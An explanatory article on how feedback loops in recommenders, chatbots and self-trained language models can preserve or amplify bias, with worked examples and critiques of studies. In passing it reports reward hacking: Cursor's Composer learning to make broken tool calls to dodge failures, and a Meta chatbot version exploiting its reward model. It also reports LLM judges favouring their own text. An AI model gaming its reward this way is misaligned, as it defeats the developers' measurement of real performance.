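# Bias and fairness in systems that learn from their own outputs and from user engagement

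## How a system comes to learn from its own outputs and its users

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees. A chatbot is software that writes replies. Companies retrain both on data collected after release, much of which exists only because an earlier version showed something to a user. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data used to train its next version. Researchers worry that these loops can preserve or worsen skew in the data. If one group of users rates more often than another, or if the system rarely shows some kinds of item, the next version can inherit the imbalance and perhaps add to it, which may harm people whose clicks did not cause it.

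### One turn of the cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a loop simple enough to follow number by number. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and, if the model is confident enough, displays the edit as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model on those key presses. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.)

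Cursor's model runs at every keystroke and cursor movement, over 400 million times a day. Each time, it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. When it shows one, the editor logs whether the programmer accepted it. That event is then converted into a label, the number training uses to score the model's choice. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. Training shifts the model toward choices that got higher rewards, the company ships the new version, and programmers' responses to its suggestions become the next batch of data. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes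 an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor designed the reward to do roughly that. The accept rate does not measure whether the code got better. The log also has no record of when programmers might have welcomed a suggestion but the model made none.

Decisions about how to label training examples, and which ones to discard, can teach a model behaviour that no user asked for. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which covers Cursor's use of the method on its coding agent, Composer. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Those examples therefore never earned a negative reward, and the model learned to make broken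 calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Few feedback loops run this fast. Most providers of language models release a new version every few months, but the order of events is much the same everywhere. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reduces it to three stages: developers collect data from users, fit a model to the data, and show users the model's results, which affect what they do next.

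### Two routes back into the training data

In self-training, a model trains on text or labels that it or an earlier version produced. Developers do this deliberately because generated examples cost less than human-made ones. It also happens by accident when developers train a later model on web pages that contain machine-written text.

A system can also influence its own training data through exposure, meaning what it shows users. The reactions come from people, but the system's choices determine what they can react to. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the standard cases in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of people the firm hired, a credit model learns about repayment only from people who got loans, and a predictive-policing model records crime only where police patrol. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025)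 point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that recommenders have the same limitation, since only recommended items receive feedback.

The group of users a system learns from can also shrink. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that work better for native speakers than for non-native speakers. Non-native speakers stop using the product, so a growing share of new recordings comes from native speakers, and the next model works even worse for non-native speakers. This may even look like success in the company's data, because the remaining users are the ones the product works for.

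When a system learns from its own outputs, researchers can compare the generated text with the human text it imitates and measure the difference. Engagement data, however, doesn't include reactions to items users never saw, so someone has to show users some of those items, for instance by selecting items at random.

### Where the routes meet: a chatbot trained on rated conversations

Chatbot developers rarely train directly on human ratings, because people cannot read every candidate reply. Instead, they build a reward model, which is trained to predict how well an output will be received and whose scores are used to train another model. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which an annotator reads two replies to the same conversation and picks the better one. It gives each reply a score, and a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference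 between scores into a probability. If replies A and B have scores a and b, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read, but if the annotators favored long or cheerful answers, it will score such answers higher.

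*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents a full loop of this kind over 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs the deployed version's conversations with the public, filters them for privacy and safety, samples them, and has annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Those rankings train the main reward model. Smaller models trained on user behaviour each predict one event, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes.

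The next step, rejection sampling, is self-training with a filter. For each sampled prompt, a candidate model writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and the top reply joins the next training set if its score clears a threshold. To help select the data, Meta also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message. Those predictions rest on users' reactions to what earlier versions of the chatbot said, so after a few rounds nobody could cleanly separate what people wanted from what the chatbot had offered them.

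A high score from a reward model can be misleading, as the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot showed. The reward model for user traffic scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, when successful versions had won between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, its win rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably, and they afterwards kept win rates below 65%. They caught the problem because they could check the first score against a second score and a live experiment.

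### The signals, and what developers read into them

An engagement signal is any recorded user behaviour that a company uses in ranking or training. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgment that developers infer from behaviour the user did not mean as a rating. Non-response is when a user sees something but no reaction is recorded.

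By YouTube's account, it added new signals to its recommender as earlier signals proved less informative than its engineers had assumed. The recommender first relied on clicks, on the assumption that people click only on videos they want to watch. By 2011, the company had noticed people clicking through one misleading thumbnail after another in search of tennis highlights. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately dropped 20%. But people also watch things they regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only videos rated four or five as time well spent. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

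*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what platform staff and academics could share at a workshop. One platform reported that predicted survey responses typically correlated only weakly with actual ones, at about 0.2, though the participants thought better predictions were possible in some cases.

Platforms rarely rely on a single signal. The code that X (2026) published for its For You feed predicts the probability of 15 different actions for each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The 15 actions include dwell, which means pausing on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found no sign of dwell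 predictions in code the company had released earlier. TikTok (2023) says it uses signals including likes, shares, follows and comments to infer what users like and what they would rather skip.

Chatbot conversations provide further training signals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mined users' follow-up messages for complaints and requests for clarification. Training on the content of those messages improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a 2026 study of implicit feedback, goes beyond messages to behavioural traces. In its reward model, these traces carried much more weight than the length of the reply, which is often the most important feature in standard reward models.

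| Signal | What the system records | What developers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating or survey answer | One to five stars | At YouTube, four or five stars mean the time was valuable |
| Thumbs up or down | An emoji on the chatbot's last reply | A helpful reply, or a poor one |
| Click | The user opened the item | Interest in the item |
| Watch time | How long the video played | The video was worth watching |
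| Dwell | A pause while scrolling | Attention, which ranking may treat as interest |
| Skip | The user passed over the item or left early | Weak appeal or a weak opening |
| Share or repost | The user passed the item on | Satisfaction, which YouTube discounts for people who share everything |
| Block, mute or report | The user pressed the control | Dislike |
| Further message | A reply to the chatbot within ten minutes | For Nie and colleagues, an engaging answer |
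| Kept edit | Suggested code stays in the codebase | The edit was good |
| Silence | No event at all | Anything from contentment to distaste |

The middle column is usually reliable, but the right-hand column is guesswork of varying quality. For example, YouTube's help page for video makers treats both ignoring a video and clicking "not interested" as evidence about its appeal, although a person may ignore a video for unrelated reasons. Copying a chatbot's answer can be read as a sign of satisfaction, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy anything, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw any reaction.

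Users' silence also becomes training data. To estimate how likely a post is to get a like, a model needs examples of people who saw the post and did not like it. Meta's signal models label each event 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, whatever the reason.

### Bias, fairness and the equal-opportunity gap

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bias from unfairness, which people conflate in everyday speech. It defines bias as a systematic deviation of data, a model or a measurement from its intended target, and the term implies no moral judgment. Fairness depends on whether the distribution of errors and benefits across people and groups meets some moral or legal standard. Many biases harm nobody, and engineers sometimes introduce one deliberately to offset another.

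A bias statistic measures one kind of skew so that researchers can compare it across training rounds. Suppose human labellers mislabel women doctors as nurses 10% of the time, and a model two rounds later does so 13% of the time. Bias amplification is an increase like this one, beyond the value in the original human data. If the model had stayed at 10%, it would not have amplified the bias, but it would still have mislabelled one woman doctor in ten. A real example comes from Meta's chatbot, which often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. Its reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. New training examples and extra comparisons cut the failure rate on a set of hard cases from 75% to 1.5%.

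Whether a skew is unfair depends partly on who bears the errors. One measure of this is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often people who merit a positive decision receive one. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group would repay. In group A, the lender's model approves 45 of the 50 who would repay and 5 who would default. In group B, it approves 30 of the 50 who would repay and 20 who would default. Each group receives 50 loans, so comparing approval rates shows no disparity. But applicants who would repay get a loan 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, so the equal-opportunity gap is 30 percentage points.

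The lender then retrains its model on its own records, which cover only the people who got loans. Among them, 10% of group A defaulted and 40% of group B. The records do not show that 20 of the group B applicants the lender turned away were good applicants, so the lender cannot compute the gap from them. A model fitted naively to these records will treat group B as four times as risky as group A, even though the two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy.

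### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether feedback loops amplify bias, and under what conditions. Chen and colleagues write that the loop in recommenders creates biases and intensifies them over time. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found the effect generally stronger for users in the minority group. Pagan and colleagues, however, write that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias, and they note that engineers in other fields often want feedback in a system. Much depends on whether training has consistent calibration, meaning that a model's outputs are about as biased as its training data and no more.

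The second question is whether users' reactions measure their preferences at all. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but the reward may not capture what users want. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, list the conflation of behaviour with preference among the persistent faults of research on recommenders. Users' stated preferences often differ from what their behaviour suggests. For example, the engineer who wrote YouTube's account admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

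Resolving one dispute does not settle the other. A stable loop could keep repeating the same error about what people wanted. Or the signals could be accurate for everyone who reacts while the loop steadily loses the people who don't.

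## The case that feedback loops amplify bias by default

People who expect feedback loops to amplify bias by default think it will grow unless someone intervenes, even if the engineers are careful and the users are unprejudiced. Early data are always a little uneven, if only by luck. A system that ranks items by past reactions gives more exposure to whatever is slightly ahead, the exposure brings in more reactions, and the next version uses those reactions as new evidence. A company can interrupt this by showing people some items it expects them to like less, but that tends to reduce clicks now in return for better information later.

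### A one-like lead

Suppose two posts each please half of the people who see them. One has 6 likes and the other has 5, and the site shows only the leader to the next 100 people. About 50 of them like it, so the count is now about 56 to 5. After ten rounds it is about 506 to 5. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that the public strongly prefers the first post, even though people like both equally. If the site had split the same 1,000 views evenly, the count would be about 256 to 255.

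Ranking by likes per view is an obvious fix, and it helps a lot. Suppose each post has had 10 views, and the leader has a like rate of 60% and the other 50%. As the leader gets more views, its rate drifts down toward its true value of 50%, and eventually a run of bad luck drops it below the other post, which then ranks first.

But suppose the second post is better and pleases 60% of viewers. After 10 views, there is about a one-in-six chance that it has 4 likes or fewer. With an estimate of 40% or less, it will stay below the first post more or less forever, because it gets no new views that could raise the estimate. The repaired system still locks in errors about items with little data. Items that appeal mostly to a small group of users tend to start with little data, so a ranking rule that looks neutral can create a fairness problem.

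### Popular films and minority tastes

The 2020 simulation *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* expresses the same process as a formula. If a log holds D ratings, and users add K more by following recommendations that are θ more popular than the log's average film, the average popularity in the log rises by Kθ/(D + K). With 1,000 old ratings, 100 new ones and recommendations that are 22 points more popular than average, it rises by 2 points. The next model trains on this log and recommends films that are more popular still.

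The algebra is correct, but the result depends on θ staying above zero in every round. Many recommenders lean toward popular items more than their training data would justify, but they don't have to. A recommender with θ at zero would have consistent calibration, which *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) identifies as an important way to guarantee stability. Each new batch of ratings also makes up a smaller share of a growing log, so the yearly rise would slow even if θ stayed constant.

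The researchers started with a public dataset of about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and gave every user a list of films. Simulated users then picked from their lists, with higher-placed films more likely to be chosen, and the researchers used a formula to generate a plausible rating for each pick. They added those ratings to the training data for the next round. They tested three algorithms, one that finds viewers with similar ratings, one that learns hidden features of users and films, and one that recommends the most popular films each user hasn't seen. Under all three, the recommendations shifted toward more popular films round by round. The shift was steepest for the algorithm that learns hidden features, which recommended quite a wide range of films at first but a markedly narrower range in later rounds.

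The dataset includes 1,709 women, who are 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Under every algorithm, the mix of genres in individual women's profiles moved significantly further from its starting point than the mix in individual men's profiles. As a group, the women's recorded tastes also moved closer to the starting tastes of the whole population, which men had mostly shaped. The men's recorded tastes moved slightly away from that starting point, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply.

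However, these simulated viewers choose films based only on their place in the list, so a woman who dislikes war films accepts one at the top as readily as a man who loves them. Real viewers would reject some of those films, which would counteract the drift by an amount that can't be estimated from this design. The researchers also point out that the system's record of people's preferences changed, but the preferences themselves may not have. A distorted record can still do harm, because the system uses it to make recommendations.

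In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt had already simulated 100 users with fixed tastes of their own. Each user has a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy an item and weighs that against its place in the list. Ten new items arrive every round. For comparison, the simulation includes an ideal recommender with exact information about what each user would enjoy, and one that recommends at random.

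When a platform trained its recommender only once, similar users briefly consumed more of the same things than they would have under the ideal recommender. When the platform retrained in every round, this excess kept growing under every algorithm except the random one, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal were generally the ones whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'. This is the best evidence in the older work that retraining, rather than recommendation alone, causes the harm, because the algorithms and the kinds of user were the same in both cases and nobody's tastes changed.

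### When exposure changes what people want

The loop can also grow if exposure changes tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a person's interest in an item as a number that can change each time the system shows the item. They call the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value in either direction, so extreme liking and extreme dislike both count. Under weak degeneracy, the interest eventually passes any given distance from its starting value but may come back, whereas under strong degeneracy it eventually stays beyond that distance.

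They prove that weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions. Above some threshold, the interest must always have some chance of going up, and below it, some chance of going down. Even an interest that moves up or down at random, as if by coin toss, meets these conditions, and nobody would call that an echo chamber. The result for strong degeneracy, which is the one that matters here, also assumes that single steps have a limited size and that, once an interest is strong enough, each step moves it further out on average by at least some fixed amount.

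In a simpler version in Jiang and colleagues' appendix, each exposure multiplies the person's interest by 1 + k, if we ignore a constant term. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten exposures and about 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten and is close to zero after fifty. Interest therefore grows without limit if k is positive and fades if k is slightly negative, as when someone hears the same song too often. Jiang and colleagues say that designers typically don't know which dynamics their users have, so their analysis of recommenders assumes the bad case and considers how a recommender could slow it down.

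One simulation modeled a person who sees 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Each click or lack of a click shifted the person's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item. Degeneration was faster when the recommender knew more about the user. It was fastest for a recommender that knew which interests would grow quickest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error came next, and random recommendations were slowest. Every recommender except the random one soon settled on a fixed set of five items.

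Adding a small amount of randomness made the well-informed recommender degenerate faster, because it led the recommender to items whose appeal grew quickly. Only larger amounts slowed the degeneration. Random recommendations stopped it altogether if the catalogue kept growing, since no item then came up often enough to cause it. The recommenders with perfect knowledge degenerated however fast the catalogue grew.

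Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, when a real recommender uses a person's reaction to one video to predict their reaction to similar ones. In their own model, the system describes each user's tastes and each item with a list of numbers, combines the two lists into a score, and converts the score into a probability that the user will like the item. Users in the model drift toward liking high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts and low-scoring items slightly less.

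For example, a score of 0.5 means the system predicts a 62% chance of a like. For a user whose sensitivity is 0.2, at the low end of the range the researchers simulated, the true chance is 69%. The system gets more likes than it predicted and raises the score, which raises the user's true chance again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the system's numbers for the user grow in every round, so the system and the user never settle. If the features of the items are uncorrelated, scores that start above zero keep rising and those that start below zero keep falling.

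The conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that users are always somewhat more enthusiastic than the system predicts, since a system that keeps correcting its prediction then has to keep raising it. The proof also shows the direction of change but not its speed. In the model, people with firm opinions barely drift, so growth could become extremely slow, and the researchers leave its rate as an open question. Their simulations suggest that keeping problematic items rare offers little protection. When just 0.1% of the items were problematic, the system still showed more and more of them to users with an initial interest, with borderline items leading to the worse ones.

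Facebook, where three of the four researchers worked, told general readers that even a slight preference for one category can lead to ever higher concentrations of it. The live experiment that accompanies the proof tested the effect of lowering a category's scores, not this claim. The researchers selected users of Facebook's video recommender for whom videos with borderline nudity, which the site's rules allow, averaged over 25% of what they saw in a week. They assigned 37,000 of these users to a treatment group and 37,000 to a control group, and multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1 for the treatment group. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

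This confirms that demotion works, but it can't show that the loop created these users' heavy exposure, because some of them may have wanted that much from the start. Adding a crude correction to a ranking designed to predict reactions increased interactions, so the original ranking had probably been showing these people more borderline material than even their own behaviour supported. The increase is also evidence against the idea that stopping amplification must reduce engagement, at least for this group over three weeks.

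### Monthly retraining in shops and music

All of that work dates from 2017 to 2021, and most of its simulations rest on invented users or film ratings. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (February 2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues built a simulation closer to how companies operate. It uses purchases and listening records instead of ratings, and it retrains the recommender every month for two simulated years. The shopping data cover 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 kinds of item. The music data cover 9,254 artists and 366 users of Last.fm, which logs what people listen to.

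The researchers ran eight recommenders with simulated users and varied how often the users followed the recommendations, from never to always. When users ignored the recommender, they chose from a mix of bestsellers, their own past favourites and a few unfamiliar items. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all sales.

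In retail, sales generally became more concentrated as people relied more on recommendations. For the worst algorithm, the concentration coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When people followed that algorithm's recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, coffee sales were 36% higher and sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. Three of the algorithms more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. In music, the same experiment changed concentration very little, and the overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%.

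The researchers attribute much of the contrast to the music data being sparser. Their accuracy tests, which they ran before the loop started, also suggest that the loop mostly magnified a narrowness that a developer could have measured beforehand. In those tests, the three algorithms that later concentrated retail sales most sharply recommended less than 8% of the retail catalogue, while the other five covered at least 39%. The algorithm that concentrated retail sales the most covered 57% of the music catalogue.

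Over time, each simulated person's consumption also narrowed, in both datasets and at every level of reliance on the recommender, including zero. This is therefore not strong support for the default view. People who never followed a recommendation presumably narrowed because the simulation has them draw 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from bestsellers, so habit and fashion create feedback loops too. At the end of the two years, the music listeners who relied most on recommendations had the most varied consumption.

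In both datasets, overall concentration grew more slowly over the months, and the researchers conclude that it approaches a ceiling. The newer model is therefore evidence of amplification in dense retail data with certain algorithms, but it doesn't show the unlimited growth in the 2019 and 2021 proofs. A ceiling of 0.95 may still be too high to help a seller of electrical outlets much.

### Models that train on their own text

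Text models can enter this kind of loop without any clicks, by training on their own output. Over repeated rounds, rare content gradually disappears from what the models produce. Researchers call this model collapse, and it matters for fairness because minorities are rarer in the data.

Take a hypothetical set of 100 biographies of surgeons, two of them about women, and a model that copies the proportions in its training data perfectly. The model writes 100 new biographies, and its successor trains only on those. The expected number of women is still two, so on average nothing has changed. But there is a 13% chance that the new set contains no women, and after that no later model can learn that women surgeons exist. If the loop runs indefinitely with no new human text, the women eventually vanish with a probability of 98%. (In the remaining 2% of cases the men do.)

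Real text generators also tend to favour whatever is already likely, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words at their estimated probabilities, and below 1 it exaggerates the differences. Suppose a model estimates that a sentence ends with "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.9, it would write "nurse" 61% of the time. If each successor learns the previous model's output rate exactly and also generates at 0.9, "nurse" reaches 67% by the fifth round. Each round adds less than two percentage points, so the change is easy to miss.

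Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether this happens to gender bias. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the cycle for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model completed real biographies from roughly their first 30 words or word pieces, so nearly half of the average text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies from three real examples.

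To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and had it choose between each person's true profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They calculated the equal-opportunity gap between men and women for each of the 28 professions, then took the root mean square of the gaps so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

In the seeded run, the combined gap rose from 13.18 points to 19.38 over the five rounds, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. The gap grew much more for some professions, in line with the stereotypes one would expect the loop to strengthen. At the start, the model recognised female nurses as nurses about 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and by the end the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from about 21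 points to 49.

The researchers call this "fairness collapse" and say that it comes before the usual signs of model collapse. This claim should be checked against their own tables. They also ran versions that restarted training from the same model each round, so only the text carried over. A control kept training on the human biographies. Every run began with a gap of 13.18 and a score of 42.14 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

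| Training text | Gap after one more round | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only (four more rounds) | 12.57 | 12.57 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| Seeded, continuing from the last model | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08 |
| Few-shot, continuing from the last model | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63 |
| Seeded, restarting each round | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14 |
| Few-shot, restarting each round | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31 |

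The control is the strongest part of the study. With more training on human text, the gap stayed at 11 to 13 points, but it rose above 18 at some point in every run on generated text. So the model's own text, and not just extra training, appears to have raised the bias. Generated text had little to do with the fall in MMLU scores in the seeded run, because a model trained only on human biographies lost nearly as much, which suggests that repeated training on biographies reduces general knowledge.

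The claim about timing holds only for the first round. In the seeded run, the gap rose by 2.7 points in that round while the MMLU score hardly moved. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed flat while MMLU dropped to 35.54. The gap then jumped to 20.37, so anyone tracking MMLU would have had plenty of warning before that jump. The improving perplexity isn't evidence that the model was doing well either, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and machine-written text gets easier to predict as it becomes more uniform.

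The few-shot run doesn't fit the idea of a spiral well. Its gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round, then fell to 13.45, almost where it started. By then the model scored 24.63 on a test where guessing gets 25, and its accuracy at picking the right profession had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that picks professions at random has no gap, because it is equally inaccurate for men and women. The bias probably shrank because the model was breaking down. Since a gap in a loop can fall for this reason, an auditor has to read it alongside accuracy.

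Other results are mixed. One test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. In the seeded run, that share fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, a slight improvement, while a different measure of gender stereotyping doubled. Two of the 28 professions, attorney and nurse, account for about two thirds of the net rise in the squared gaps. The figure for fashion models swung from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's between the fourth and fifth rounds. This swing looks like noise, and the tables give no error ranges.

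When training restarted each round, most of the increase in bias came in the first round, and the seeded version showed almost no further growth. This looks more like a one-time effect of using generated text than a bias that compounds. The model also has only 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently. They studied only gender and occupation in English, and filtering the generated text might have changed the outcome.

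Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of experiment. They followed chains of models in which each generation trained on data that earlier generations had labelled or created. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline over the generations, even when the original dataset was unbiased, so cleaning the initial data isn't enough to prevent the decline. The models' own errors can fall more heavily on one group, and the next generation trains on those errors as if they were correct.

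### When a model judges its own work

Developers often filter generated text before they train on it, but the filter is frequently another language model, or the same one, acting as a judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied models that score their own output above other text that people consider equally good. They found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and humans more often than chance. When they trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own text also grew.

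A preference like that can compound quickly if the judge's choices become training data. Suppose a model writes half its text in each of two equally good styles, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of the judge's preferred style by 1.5. That style makes up 60% of the text after one round and 88% after five. The judge's rising scores would look like progress, even though no human had expressed a preference.

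Whether a model's preference for its own writing is unfair depends on who writes differently. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models screening résumés favoured those they had written themselves over human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Applicants who used the same model as the employer had an advantage over equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If an employer later trains a screening model on those decisions, the training data will include that advantage as if it showed who deserved an interview.

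## The case that loops can be kept stable

Other researchers think amplification depends on conditions a designer can control, mainly how a model turns its estimates into answers and how much new human data is added to the training set in each round. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University work out these conditions and derive a limit on how far bias can grow, however long the loop runs. Some researchers also argue, mostly about politics on video sites, that people's own demand explains skewed consumption better than ranking does. Good evidence supports both arguments, but both are weaker when the training data consist of user reactions.

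### Sampling and picking the top answer

Suppose a collection of photographs shows women who work in hospitals. Two thirds are labeled as nurses and one third as doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. Some users let a model label their new photos, and the developer trains the next model on the enlarged collection.

Suppose 67% of the women in a photo collection are labeled as nurses. A model trained on the collection that always picks the more likely label will label every woman a nurse. If it labels as many new photos of women as the collection already held, the share labeled as nurses rises to 83%, and the next model learns a stronger bias. A model that samples its answers labels women as nurses at random about two thirds of the time, which keeps the share at about 67%. In text models, lowering the temperature from 1 toward 0 moves the system from sampling to always giving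 the most likely answer.

Sampling preserves the overall proportion, which the next model learns from, but it reduces accuracy. Answering "nurse" every time is right for 67% of the photos, while answering at random in the right proportions is right for only 56%. Sampling also does little for an individual doctor, since the model still calls two thirds of the women doctors nurses.

Some models that always pick the top answer still behave as if they were sampling. Suppose an image classifier is trained on photos of women, some of them labelled doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes those women from the others. If it is trained until it fits every example, it memorises which photos had the doctor label and gives the same label to new photos that resemble them, so its answers come out in roughly the training proportions. Nakkiran and Bansal proposed this as a general conjecture in 2020.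 Experiments on image classifiers support it, but nobody had shown that it holds for language models when Taori and Hashimoto wrote.

### A ceiling on the drift

In Taori and Hashimoto's setting, the developer starts with human-labelled examples. In each round, people add m new examples, the current model labels another k, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far.

A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ if the bias statistic of the trained model's outputs differs on average from that of its training data by at most δ. The 2023 version of the paper renames this property "uniform faithfulness". This bound must hold for every possible labelling of the same kind of inputs, because the labels change as the loop runs. If it does, and the error doesn't grow as the dataset grows, amplification never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m.

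The formula comes from balancing the two kinds of new data. Let b be the training set's current average skew. Each of the k model labels has a skew of at most b + δ, and each of the m human labels has none. b stops rising when the extra skew from the model labels, kδ, equals the dilution from the human labels, mb, so b settles at or below kδ/m. The model then adds its own error of δ, for a total of at most δ × (m + k)/m.

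If the error is 0.02 and each round has 200 human labels and 800 model labels, the multiplier is 5 and the bias statistic can move by at most 0.10. With 20 human and 980 model labels, the multiplier is 50 and the limit is 1.00, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because a proportion can't move by more than 1 anyway.

Keeping old data also helps, even without new human data. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 human labels, adds 1,000 model labels per round and keeps everything, with the same error of 0.02. The more detailed form of the bound gives a ceiling of about 0.06 after 10 rounds and 0.10 after 100, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Training only on the latest model's outputs would raise the ceiling to 0.22 after 10 rounds and past 1 at the fiftieth. The loop that eventually erased women surgeons in the earlier example discarded its old data in this way. Accumulation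 slows the drift, but the ceiling keeps rising unless new human labels limit it.

By the same algebra, if a training method reliably produces outputs less biased than its data, each round reduces the skew, so a designer could in principle use a feedback loop to remove bias.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks, retraining the model each time on a growing mixture of human and model labels. (For simplicity, "human" here includes any label from the original dataset.)

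The most stable result came from an image classifier trained on data in which half the images were dogs and the rest came from nine other classes. Over 90 rounds, the dataset grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Because the model had more data, its accuracy also improved, by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second. In another version, the model was trained on only 50,000 randomly chosen images each round, so that the calibration error could not shrink. The share of dogs then rose more and came closer to the theoretical upper limit, but stayed below it.

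Gender predictions were much less stable in the second task, which used imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects in it. Earlier work had found that 67% of its cooking pictures were labelled as showing women, while a model trained on them gave that label to 84%. Taori and Hashimoto looked at all the activities with a similar skew, where women made up 70% of the labels on average. Their first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. In activities where men predominated, the female share fell from 31% in the data to below 10%.

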